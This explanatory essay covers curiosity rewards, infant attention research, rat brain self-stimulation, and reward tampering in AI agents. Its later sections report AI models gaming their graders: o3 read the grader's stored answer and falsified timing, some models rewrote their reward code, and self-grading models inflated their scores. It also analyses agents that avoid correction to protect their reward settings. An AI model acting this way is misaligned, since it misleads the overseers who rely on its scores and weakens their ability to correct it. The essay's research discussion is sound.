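| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in error on the observation just seen | 2.94 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the picture | 6.84 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |

Rewarding prediction error failed badly. The shortcut of judging progress from a single observation did worse than no curiosity, which Bhaskara and Wang attribute to such judgments being unreliable. Random network distillation did well or badly depending on whether its designers gave it the noise-free part of the world as input.

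The best of these rewards is Bhaskara and Wang's own. Another network estimates how much error will remain in each place once the model has finished learning, and the agent is rewarded only for error above that level. For the coin-flip screen, the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The estimate can become accurate early because it is easier to learn how predictable a place is than to learn what it contains. For the random cells, it came within 5 per cent of the correct value after 400 steps. The grid is a very small test, though, and an easy one for an agent that moves at random, since no walls keep it out of the learnable half.

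*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures progress between successive versions of the model. One network estimates the error the previous version would have made in a given situation. The reward is this estimate minus the current version's error on a new observation, measured before the model trains on it. On coin flips, the reward averages about zero.

They compared it with other rewards on a task in which a car explores a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. The table shows the percentage of possible combinations of position and speed that each agent reached. It also includes another remedy, in which the agent trains several models and is rewarded where their predictions disagree. The models should eventually stop disagreeing about a coin flip because they all predict 0.5, but training several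 models takes more computation.

| Source of reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Features limited to what the agent affects | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |

Learning progress had the smallest drop in performance when noise was added, but without noise it scored well below two of the other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version could be chance, because each method had only five runs and the results varied widely. The collapse in the first row is much clearer, and is expected when the agent triggers the noise. *CIG* (2026) uses the same kind of test, in which the agent controls when a patch of the picture changes but not what appears there.

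Rewarding learning progress also has a weakness, because progress depends on what the learner can currently learn. A subject that takes long practice before anything improves will earn no reward at first, just like noise. Bhaskara and Wang regard something close to this as an advantage, since a model of limited size shouldn't waste effort on what it can't master. That is reasonable if the model's abilities are fixed, but less so if it could learn the hard subject after mastering an easier one.

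### Curiosity in language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning can always produce unpredictable noise by writing nonsense. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, discusses what should count as novelty for such a model and warns that incoherent output can inflate some of the novelty measures that take less compute.

*CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable reasoning steps, with a penalty to stop a few extremely rare words from dominating the score. These measures limit the reward a model can get from noise, but they do not identify which surprises are worth rewarding. The survey also describes INTUITOR, which instead trains a model using only its own certainty as the reward. This removes the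 incentive to write nonsense, but it can reward wrong answers when the model is certain of them.

Another option is not to reward uncertainty. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up outside information when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app. Uncertainty triggers the lookup but is not rewarded, so the agent has no incentive to seek uncertainty out.

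### What infants look at

Infants also have to choose what to watch. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months a series of animated boxes. Each box opened repeatedly to reveal either a toy or nothing. The probability of a toy was fixed for each box but differed between boxes. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for one second.

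A simple statistical model estimated the probability p of each new event from counts of what the infant had already seen. The researchers measured surprise as −log₂ p, in bits, so an event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3. Infants were most likely to look away at very predictable or very surprising events, and least likely at around 1.25 bits. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes on the screen at once, produced the same U-shaped curve.

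The effect was small and only just statistically significant in the first experiment (p = 0.049), but considerably larger in the second. In both, the researchers had to discard about a fifth of the trials because the eye-tracker had stopped them too early. Averaging over infants with different habits might also have produced the curve, but *The Goldilocks Effect in Infant Auditory Attention* reports that later work found the same curve within individual infants.

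This result doesn't show that infants avoid noise, though people often read it that way. A box whose toy appears half the time gives about 1 bit of surprise at every opening, close to the level the infants preferred, even after there is nothing more to learn from it. An infant who simply preferred intermediate surprise would therefore keep watching, much like the agent in front of the coin-flip screen.

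de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, object that the best level of complexity is arbitrary and must change as a child gains experience. They favour learning progress. In their task, a shape disappeared and came back in one of four places, one of which was more likely than the others. For each appearance they calculated the information gain, meaning how much it should change an ideal learner's expectations. With a coin flip, this shrinks towards zero as the learner becomes sure of the odds.

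Eight-month-olds looked longer when there was more information to gain. Surprise had no detectable effect of its own, although infants looked longer when the sequence as a whole was less predictable. This fits a preference for learning progress better than a fixed preference for intermediate surprise.

The study's headline result, a link between infants' sensitivity to information and their IQ at age three and a half, is weaker. De Boer and colleagues found no link in the analysis they had registered in advance. They found one when they used a more flexible analysis, and it came mainly from the most sensitive third of the 60 or so children.

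None of this shows that the preference is innate, since an eight-month-old has had time to learn where to look. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* reports that infants learn to give less weight to the less informative parts of a sequence, so at least some of their selectivity comes from experience. De Boer and colleagues leave open how much of that selectivity is present at birth.

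### Which changes matter

Each of these rewards has an inductive bias, a built-in assumption about which changes are worth a learner's time. Raw prediction error rewards every failed prediction as if it came from inexperience, which would be right in a world without chance. Pathak and colleagues' features pick out changes that reveal what the agent just did. Random network distillation rewards changes unlike anything the agent has seen before, and learning progress rewards practice on whatever has been getting easier to predict. Engineers wrote all of these rules by hand, although automatic searches have also found rewards for play and rules for curiosity.

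None of these rules depends on what the knowledge is for. If a wallpaper pattern and the route to food are equally hard to learn, a reward for progress is the same for both. By contrast, the newborn's attraction to faces directs attention to something that has mattered to human infants for a very long time, whether or not the infant is still learning from it.

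## Self-stimulation and what keeps learners from it

An agent stuck in front of a noisy screen collects reward that its designers meant for learning about the world. A learner that can trigger its reward signal directly can get reward even more easily. Researchers call this self-stimulation or wireheading, after experiments in which rats sent electric current into their own brains.

The psychologist James Olds first noticed the effect in a rat roaming freely in an open enclosure. Each press of a hand-held button sent a quarter-second of current into the rat's brain, and the rat kept going back to where it had last received the current (National Academy of Sciences, *James Olds*, 1999). Olds and Milner then let rats control the current with a lever, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). For three hours each press delivered a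 brief pulse, and for another half-hour the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner counted the half-minute intervals in which a rat pressed at least once (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). Rats with an electrode in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, kept pressing for long periods. At some other sites the rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives hourly rates of pressing for a range of brain sites. Each press delivered at most half a second of current, so a rat had to keep pressing to get more.

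| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Any site, no rewarding current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, further forward | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Rewarding sites were common. In an early attempt to sample the midbrain and forebrain at random, 36 of 76 electrodes made rats seek the current and 11 made them avoid it. Seeking an increase in stimulation was hard to reconcile with drive theory, which held that all reward comes from a fall in stimulation, such as the easing of hunger.

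One rat pressed a lever for brain stimulation more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to reach the next lever, and they endured far stronger shocks than rats deprived of food for 24 hours would endure for a meal. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus neglected the food even as they starved. The short session forced more of a choice between the two levers than a rat with all day to press both would face.

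### Pleasure, or only wanting

The current may not have felt good. By the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward pathways, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* why they came to disagree. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never ate voluntarily, yet they still licked their lips normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats work harder for food, but they showed no more sign of liking it.

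Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards a reward and the cues that predict it. Wanting can occur without liking and even without awareness. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but pressed the cocaine button more.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) explains brain-stimulation reward in the same way. This account fits an older result from *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), in which every rat that began eating when the current came on would also press at a high rate to get it. A current that makes things attractive could produce both behaviors. If the current simply made the rats hungry, and hunger is unpleasant, they should have avoided it.

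Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, links motivation and pleasure more closely, arguing that genes specify a goal, such as a sweet taste, and that this one specification makes the animal both work for the goal and feel good on reaching it. This would be a simple arrangement, but simplicity alone doesn't explain why the rats that liked sugar would not seek it.

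Olds considered a simpler version of the wanting account, in which each pulse only makes the rat want the next one. He tested it by making rats run a maze to reach the pedal. On the first run of the day, when a rat had received no current since the day before, the average time fell from over 100 seconds on day one to about 50, 30 and then 12 on later days. The rats were therefore running towards something they remembered. They may have remembered pleasure, or the maze may have become a cue that triggered wanting. In both cases the current changed what the rats did, which is enough to create a problem for a reinforcement learner, whether or not it feels anything.

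### Why the button wins

A reinforcement learner usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward t steps from now counts for 0.99ᵗ of its amount. Suppose a learner can either press a button for a reward of 1 at every step, or look for food and get a reward of 10 every 20 steps, starting 20 steps from now.

button: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

food: 10 × (0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + …) = 10 × 0.818 / (1 − 0.818) ≈ 45

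A learner that has tried both eating and pressing the button prefers the button, and by its own measure this is no mistake. It would prefer eating only if each meal were worth more than about 22. If eating keeps the learner alive, the reward has stopped tracking fitness, but nothing in the learner's calculation reflects that. If the learner has never pressed the button, its estimate of the button's value may still be zero, and it will go on eating.

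In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau describe a more general version of the button, a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. Ring and Orseau ask which idealised agents with unlimited computing power would use it.

An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show a constant reward of 1, the highest possible. It would do so by the time its confidence that the box exists passed 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold rises from about 67 per cent when r is 0.5 to about 91 per cent when r is 0.9, because an agent that is already doing well has less to gain. An agent whose goal is to see certain observations would have the box display them. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly would choose an easily predicted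 sequence and stop observing the world.

An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment is the exception. It learns nothing from reading back what it wrote itself, so it leaves the box alone most of the time. This is a point in favour of curiosity as a built-in drive. But the agent also prefers whatever it can't predict, so in a world with real randomness it could end up watching the coin-flip screen.

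Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. With the box available, the reward-maximising agent now behaves as if its only aim were to survive, because only a change to its own code can interrupt its maximum reward. Ring and Orseau present these as informal arguments about ideal agents.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two ways an agent could interfere with its reward. It could tamper with the reward function, which in a machine is usually a program on a nearby computer, or with the information that goes into that function. They put Olds and Milner's rats in the first group. A self-driving car that finds a fault in its satellite receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving would belong in the second.

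In their running example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, but its designer wants only diamonds there. In one version, two squares on the grid hold the settings of the reward function, and the agent can flip a setting between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and collect rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the settings are fixed but the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering its view with them and then going to the goal area.

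Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards, also suggested a remedy for the first kind of tampering in 2007. The agent should judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t, Θₜ for the settings of the reward function at that time, and k for the present. The agent adds up the following amounts over all future steps:

standard agent: R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

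agent with the remedy: R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The only change is from Θₜ to Θₖ. Suppose the current settings reward diamonds, and the agent considers switching them to reward rocks, which are closer. The standard agent counts the rocks at their new, higher value. The other agent uses its current settings to evaluate the same future, in which the goal area is full of rocks, and rejects the plan.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of this agent. One version takes into account that new settings would change its later behaviour, so it has a reason to protect its current settings, even when they are wrong. In the grid, the settings start out wrongly rewarding rocks, and a person standing on one square will correct them if the agent passes. This version avoids the person and collects rocks. The other version plans as if its present settings would govern all its later actions. It has no reason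 to avoid the correction, so it passes the person and collects diamonds. However, it also won't protect good settings from an accident.

The remedy depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook:

- The settings must not affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others could read them, an agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate.
- The current reward function must score the state of the world and ignore what the settings will be later.
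- For the version that protects its settings, these must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change them to learn something from how people react.

The remedy does not stop the second kind of tampering. The reward function stays the same, but its input now shows fake diamonds. Ring and Orseau likewise observe that the self-modifying program for which Schmidhuber proposed the remedy would still use a delusion box. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes calculating reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens won't believe there is a diamond behind it. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent could exploit misinterpretations.

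All of this removes a planning agent's reason to tamper, but many learners find the button by accident and change after pressing it.

### Five barriers

The simplest protection is to keep the reward signal out of the learner's reach. A wild rat has no electrode with which to stimulate its hypothalamus, although drugs partly bypass this barrier. Engineers can isolate or encrypt a machine's reward process. Everitt and colleagues don't expect these measures to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way past most defences.

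Satiation is another barrier. If each press in a row is worth half as much as the one before, endless pressing is worth only 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.99), or about 2, much less than food. If the button's value recovers while the learner eats, the learner will press it occasionally between meals, which does little harm. However, satiation has to act on the signal after the point where the learner stimulates it. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed about 1,000 times when it had one hour a day and about the same number when it had all 24. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing until they were exhausted.

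Aversion works by adding a penalty. In the example, a single shock worth −50 on the way to the button would not stop a learner that knew both values from pressing it, because 100 − 50 is still more than 45. A penalty of more than 0.55 on every press would stop it. This is one reason an aversion that comes with the reward itself, like the sickness that follows a poisoned meal, can be more effective than an obstacle in front of it.

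The current could apparently also become too strong. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that delivered the same pulses, but one raised the current slightly for the next press and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range for hours. A stronger current reaches more cells, and Olds found that pressing sometimes fell as the current spread in the middle of the hypothalamus, where punishing areas are mixed with rewarding ones.

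A learner may also never try the button. Suppose it has ten possible actions and picks one at random on one step in every hundred. If the button is always within reach, the learner will press it by chance about once every 1,000 steps, which is soon enough to discover what it does. If reaching the button takes a long sequence of unrewarded actions, the learner may never get there. Olds removed this barrier by placing the pedal where a rat would step on it when looking out of the box's only opening. Even rats that received no rewarding current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour. With an electrode at one of the best sites, a rat began searching eagerly after its first pulse and learned to press the pedal within a minute or two.

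With enough foresight, a learner can deliberately avoid the first try. Many people stay away from heroin because they expect that it would change what they want. This requires some way to learn about the danger without trying the drug, such as a warning, and a rat has none. It also requires the learner to judge the future by what it cares about now, which is much the same rule as Schmidhuber's remedy, except that nobody programmed it into people. A person who looked only at the total reward to come might choose the heroin, but someone who wants their children to do well, and can see that an addict would neglect them, has a reason not to.

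### Would a trained agent want reward at all?

Whether machines would acquire this last kind of protection depends on what training makes them care about. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that machines generally will not care mainly about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

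The argument starts from what reward does in a common family of training methods called policy gradients. In the simplest of these, the change to the network's weights θ after an action a in situation s is

Δθ = α × reward × ∇ log π(a | s)

α sets the size of the step, π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇ marks the direction in weight space that raises this probability fastest. Reward enters the update only as a multiplier. It strengthens whatever produced the action, and the policy doesn't have to represent reward at all. If a robot receives reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. An action the robot has never taken, such as seizing the reward button, gets no direct reinforcement.

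According to some theorems, a reinforcement learner will eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems hold only if the learner tries everything, which no real agent could do and survive. If the theorems did apply to people, everyone would end up travelling across the world to take the most rewarding drug. A robot that cares about tidying and understands its own training also has a reason not to press the button, because it can see that pressing it would make it care about something else.

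Turner also rejects the argument that because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that want reward. Training equally selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the bin. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people do not single-mindedly pursue it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop AI training from human feedback, questioned how much limited exploration can explain. Limited exploration would teach an agent to want the task instead of the reward only if the two matched almost perfectly wherever the agent did explore, and in practice they usually differ slightly. A model that learns from human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by thinking about what the rater will like, so training keeps reinforcing that thought even if the model never comes near a reward button. This seems to me the weakest point in Turner's case.

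Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain separates a steering subsystem from a learning subsystem, argued for the weaker claim that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Early in training, doing the task is how the agent gets reward, so it may come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task and then learns enough about itself, it can deliberately avoid situations where it would be rewarded for something else, as people avoid addictive drugs. Byrnes pointed out that this is not reassuring in itself, because an agent could protect a bad goal from correction in the same way.

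The comparison with addiction gives some support to both sides. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Trying a powerful reward is therefore dangerous, but most people who try it keep other priorities. Christiano doubted that people are a good guide, because much in the human brain besides reinforcement learning shapes what they pursue. Turner's essay also covers only methods without explicit planning. A program that searches ahead for the highest score is built to be much closer to a reward optimizer.

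Turner has since withdrawn part of the argument, which assumed that an agent would form its other goals before it had any idea of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

### Errors that attract and errors that repel

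Only some mistakes in a reward function cause this problem, because a learner avoids what is scored too low and seeks out what is scored too high. Christiano called this a hedonic asymmetry in 2020. Suppose a robot can spend each hour on any of 100 chores, each worth about 10 points, and a fault scores one chore at −1,000 and another at +1,000. These errors are about the same size. The robot soon stops doing the first chore, so the household loses one chore in a hundred. But it then spends every hour on the second.

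A missing penalty makes the reward too high, so a learner will also seek out ways to do damage without being penalized. A reward that is too low can still keep the learner from a good outcome if it falls on the only route there. This error is also harder to discover, because the learner stops going where the reward is too low.

Christiano used the asymmetry to explain why lasting pleasure seems so much harder to produce than lasting misery. Animals have always searched for easy rewards, and those that found one and stayed there left fewer descendants. Selection would therefore have favored traits that prevent this, such as boredom, but would have favored limits on suffering much less strongly. This explanation is plausible but has not been tested much. The lack of satiation at Olds's hypothalamic sites fits it well, because rats' ancestors could not stimulate those cells with a wire, so selection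 would not have favored a defense against it.

### Language models and their own grades

Language models now train and work in settings where they can sometimes access the program that grades them. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring of its tasks in 0.7 per cent of runs on a large set of general software tasks and in about 30 per cent of runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. METR suggested that o3 might have done this more often on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program.

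In one of those tasks, o3 had to write faster code. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the answer the grader had already computed, and it interfered with the grader's timing. The false timing is input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms, since the scoring rule stayed the same. These scores did not train the model, so the habit came from earlier training.

Direct changes to the reward function have been much rarer in experiments. In 2024 Anthropic trained models on a series of tasks that they could cheat on, starting with flattery, and then gave them access to the code for their own reward. The models rewrote that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for the 2022 essay, and describes most of what people call reward hacking as finding unintended ways to pass a test. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model seeks the reward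 signal or has learned to pass tests, because the two kinds of model would often act alike. Turner proposes testing whether a model, after ordinary training, chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and interferes with the signal to get it.

The closest equivalent to Olds's lever is a model that grades itself. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested two small models, with seven and eight billion adjustable weights, on three tasks. When a model's grades for its own work determined its reward, the grades rose without a matching rise in accuracy. This inflation was greatest in summarising, where a good answer is hard to define. It shrank when the models still graded themselves but the grades no longer affected the reward, although some overconfidence remained.

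## How fixed innate signals can steer concepts learned later

An innate reward for sweetness is easy to explain. The tongue has receptors for sugar, their nerves run to much the same place in every brain, and genes can specify a circuit there that responds to their signals. But people also care about friends, debts and death, which have no receptors. People learn these concepts after birth, and the brain cells that come to represent them differ from one person to the next. Genes can't specify in advance which cells those will be, so it is unclear how they could make anyone care about what the cells represent.

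Steven Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he describes a person's knowledge as a large, unlabeled data structure. Some pattern of activity in it represents being insulted, and that pattern has to trigger the right innate reaction without a label to identify it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the same puzzle in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. According to Web Directions' summary of the interview, *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he found it mysterious that evolution could hard-code a desire for social standing, since detecting social standing takes complex processing. In a later interview with Patel, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone recalled Sutskever saying that he knew of no good theory of how evolution does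 this, but Marblestone thought Byrnes had one.

### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each takes 2 bits to record because it is one of four kinds. The brain has about 80 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them, called synapses. Identifying one of those neurons takes about 36 bits.

| What to record | Bits | Multiple of the genome |
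|---|---|---|
| The whole genome | 6 × 10⁹ (0.75 gigabytes) | 1 |
| Whether each synapse is strong or weak | 10¹⁴ | about 17,000 |
| Which neuron each synapse leads to | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | about 600,000 |

Much of the genome also serves needs that all cells share, even yeast. The genome therefore can't contain a list of the brain's connections. This doesn't prove that learning supplies the rest, because a short set of instructions can produce a large structure. Genes build a liver without listing its cells, and they could build a repetitive pattern of synapses in the same way, but they can't specify 100 trillion unrelated connections.

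An innate fear of death would be hard to build because the neurons it would need to attach to depend on what each person learns. The genome has room for such a circuit, since specifying one attached to 100 particular neurons would take about 3,600 bits, less than a millionth of the genome.

Innate rewards need little space in the genome too. Patel compares each one to a line of computer code. A thousand lines of 50 characters would take 50 kilobytes, less than 0.01 per cent of the genome. Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines to describe all of a person's innate rewards, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. If that is roughly right, most adult desires must be learned, but the innate part could still be quite intricate.

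### Turner's argument that values are "inaccessible to the genome"

In 2022 Alex Turner, whose argument about reward appeared in the previous section, argued that the genome has no direct access to most of what people value. The argument goes as follows:

1. People learn concepts such as death during their lives, mostly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where the fine connections start out random.
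2. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ between people, and nothing in the genome indicates which they will be.
3. To make people fear death directly, the genome would have to specify a circuit that fires when they think about death and not otherwise.
4. That circuit would need either a fixed address for the concept or a way of searching the brain for it. No fixed address exists, and the genome would have to contain the search procedure before there was a brain to search.

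Turner compares this to an engineer who wants an AI system to value trees. Before training, the engineer would have to write a program that could examine the finished network and count the trees it believes exist. Turner thinks the same obstacle rules out innate circuits that detect when people are thinking about their families or believe someone is cheating them. Innate reactions to sensory input don't face this obstacle. Cells in the retina have predictable positions, so genes could wire a detector for cute faces to them.

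One reader objected to the second step, suggesting that concepts might form at predictable distances from one another, so a fixed location for "edge" might determine the location for "person". Turner answered that people blind from birth use much of the visual cortex for other things. A circuit that located "person" by its distance from the visual areas would fail to find it in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. The reader replied that a large change in anatomy might leave the relevant connections intact. That is possible, but nobody offered evidence for it.

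The fourth step is weaker. One reader suggested that the genome might pick out a concept by example. It could encode a few rough, compressed pictures of trees, and the brain could then find the neuron that responded most strongly to them. Another pointed out that animals had elaborate circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex. A cortex that learns to predict the body's internal state will connect "dangerous-looking stranger" to a racing heart without separate instruction. A third reader proposed that a crude innate detector needs to match the right concept only roughly and only at one early stage, as when a chick imprints on whatever large thing moves nearby.

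Turner agreed that such methods were possible but doubted they would work reliably for a concept as abstract as being cheated. Turner put the probability that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 4 per cent, raised it to 8 per cent after a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "directly". All three suggestions leave the search to a learning process that runs after birth, and Turner never denied that genes could influence values that way. The argument works well against the idea that the genome specifies in advance which neurons will represent death, but not against a learning rule that finds, in each new brain, whichever neurons predict a particular innate signal.

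### Miller's objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised the argument later in 2022. He focused on shard theory, Turner and Quintin Pope's account of how values grow out of a few crude innate rewards. Miller thought the theory came too close to the old idea that the mind is a blank slate.

Much of Miller's evidence concerned heritability, the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 analysis of studies covering more than 14 million pairs of twins and 17,804 traits. Average heritability was 49 per cent, and sharing a home typically made little difference. Political and religious values are also moderately heritable. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, whereas Miller took shard theory to predict that genes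 would matter less as experience accumulated.

These figures show that genes influence values, but they don't show how. Almost everyone's genes give them two feet, yet the number of feet a person has is barely heritable, because most people who lack a foot lost it in an accident. Skill at mathematics is heritable, as Turner pointed out, although evolution is very unlikely to have built a circuit for algebra. A gene might build part of a circuit for respecting authority, or it might slightly change how good it feels to belong to a group, and a twin study could give the same result in either case.

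Byrnes thought the rise with age was what we should expect if people inherit different reward functions. A child who would find authoritarian ideas appealing may never come across them at home, but an adult has met many more ideas and ways of living, and has had time to settle on the ones that suit them.

Miller also argued that the genome never needs to "scan" a finished brain, because genes that happen to build a useful trait spread, and that by Turner's reasoning evolution could never have produced a spine. But a spine forms in the same place in every embryo, as does the circuit for blinking, which works at birth. The puzzle is how a circuit can connect to something whose location depends on learning. Natural selection can't favour such a circuit unless some developmental process can build it.

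His stronger point was that selection has made thousands of species good at avoiding what kills them. Jumping spiders, for instance, have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind. Turner accepted this. The spider avoids death without a concept of death, which suggests that many apparent innate values might also depend on simpler detectors.

### Two subsystems with separate senses

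Byrnes begins his answer by dividing the brain into two parts. In the chapter *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he assigns more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala. Its outputs are useless at first and become useful through learning. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. Genes specify its circuits in some detail.

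Byrnes describes the steering subsystem as a collection of many unrelated rules, like the part of tax software that lists which forms each state requires. When an animal is underfed, for instance, one set of rules makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain. Other rules differ between species, rewarding squirrels for burying nuts and people for winning status.

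Each subsystem receives its own sensory input. Signals from the eyes go to the visual cortex, which learns to interpret them, and also to the superior colliculus in the brainstem, whose detectors are mostly innate. Taste and smell signals also take two routes. Byrnes thinks this duplication is necessary, though the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of evolution's clumsy design. For example, a dark shape expanding in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a diving bird, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run when they see one. The genome couldn't use the visual cortex as the detector, because no one can predict which of its neurons, if any, will respond to such shapes. Animals still need a learning system to recognize things too specific for a detector to have evolved, such as the smell of one particular tree.

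The innate detectors are crude. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, online version last changed November 2025), a circuit for detecting spiders will also respond to centipedes and will miss a venomous spider that sits still. The circuit responds to simple patterns of shape and motion, much like the face template that newborns may have. What the steering subsystem can detect therefore differs from what people care about.

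### From a skittering shape to the word "spider"

Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls short-term predictors connect learned concepts to innate reactions. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as flinching or tasting salt, a fraction of a second before it happens. Its inputs come from the learning subsystem and can include any concept the person has acquired. Its teaching signal is the reaction itself. Byrnes places most of these predictors in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum.

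Marblestone uses the example of something small, dark and fast skittering towards a person. An innate detector fires and the person flinches. Suppose that by this time the cortex has learned a concept of spiders, which becomes active whenever the person sees one. The predictor starts with a connection of strength 0 from this concept. After each encounter, a simple learning rule changes the strength by half the error:

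change in strength = 0.5 × (reaction − prediction)

| Encounter | Prediction | Reaction | Error | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

Now suppose someone says, "There's a spider on your back." The innate detector has nothing to respond to. But the cortex has learned to associate the word with the animal, so the word activates the same concept and the predictor outputs 0.875. The steering subsystem can respond to a strong prediction as it would to its own detector firing, and the person flinches.

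Patel objected that nobody had ever trained the predictor on that sentence. Marblestone replied that this wasn't necessary, because the predictor takes its input from the cortex, which had already done the generalising. The genome specifies a crude detector, a reaction and a rule for learning to predict the reaction, but nothing about the word "spider". The procedure would work just as well in a language that didn't exist when the genes evolved.

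The same rule would strengthen the connection from anything else that was active. If the person was daydreaming about a song during the first encounter, the song would also get a strength of 0.5, and hearing it later would cause half a flinch. Byrnes suggests that involuntary attention prevents this. When the detector fires, it turns the person's eyes and thoughts to the spider, so the song is no longer active when learning takes place. He also proposes that a predictor trained on what people see stops learning while they are only imagining or remembering.

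A false warning weakens the predictor only if the steering subsystem overrides it. The predictor then learns that no reaction was due, and its strength falls from 0.875 to about 0.44 after one false alarm. If the steering subsystem accepts the prediction instead, the predicted reaction becomes the actual one, so the error is zero and the strength doesn't change. In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem switches between accepting predictions and overriding them. When it switches matters, because a mistaken fear would never fade if it always accepted them.

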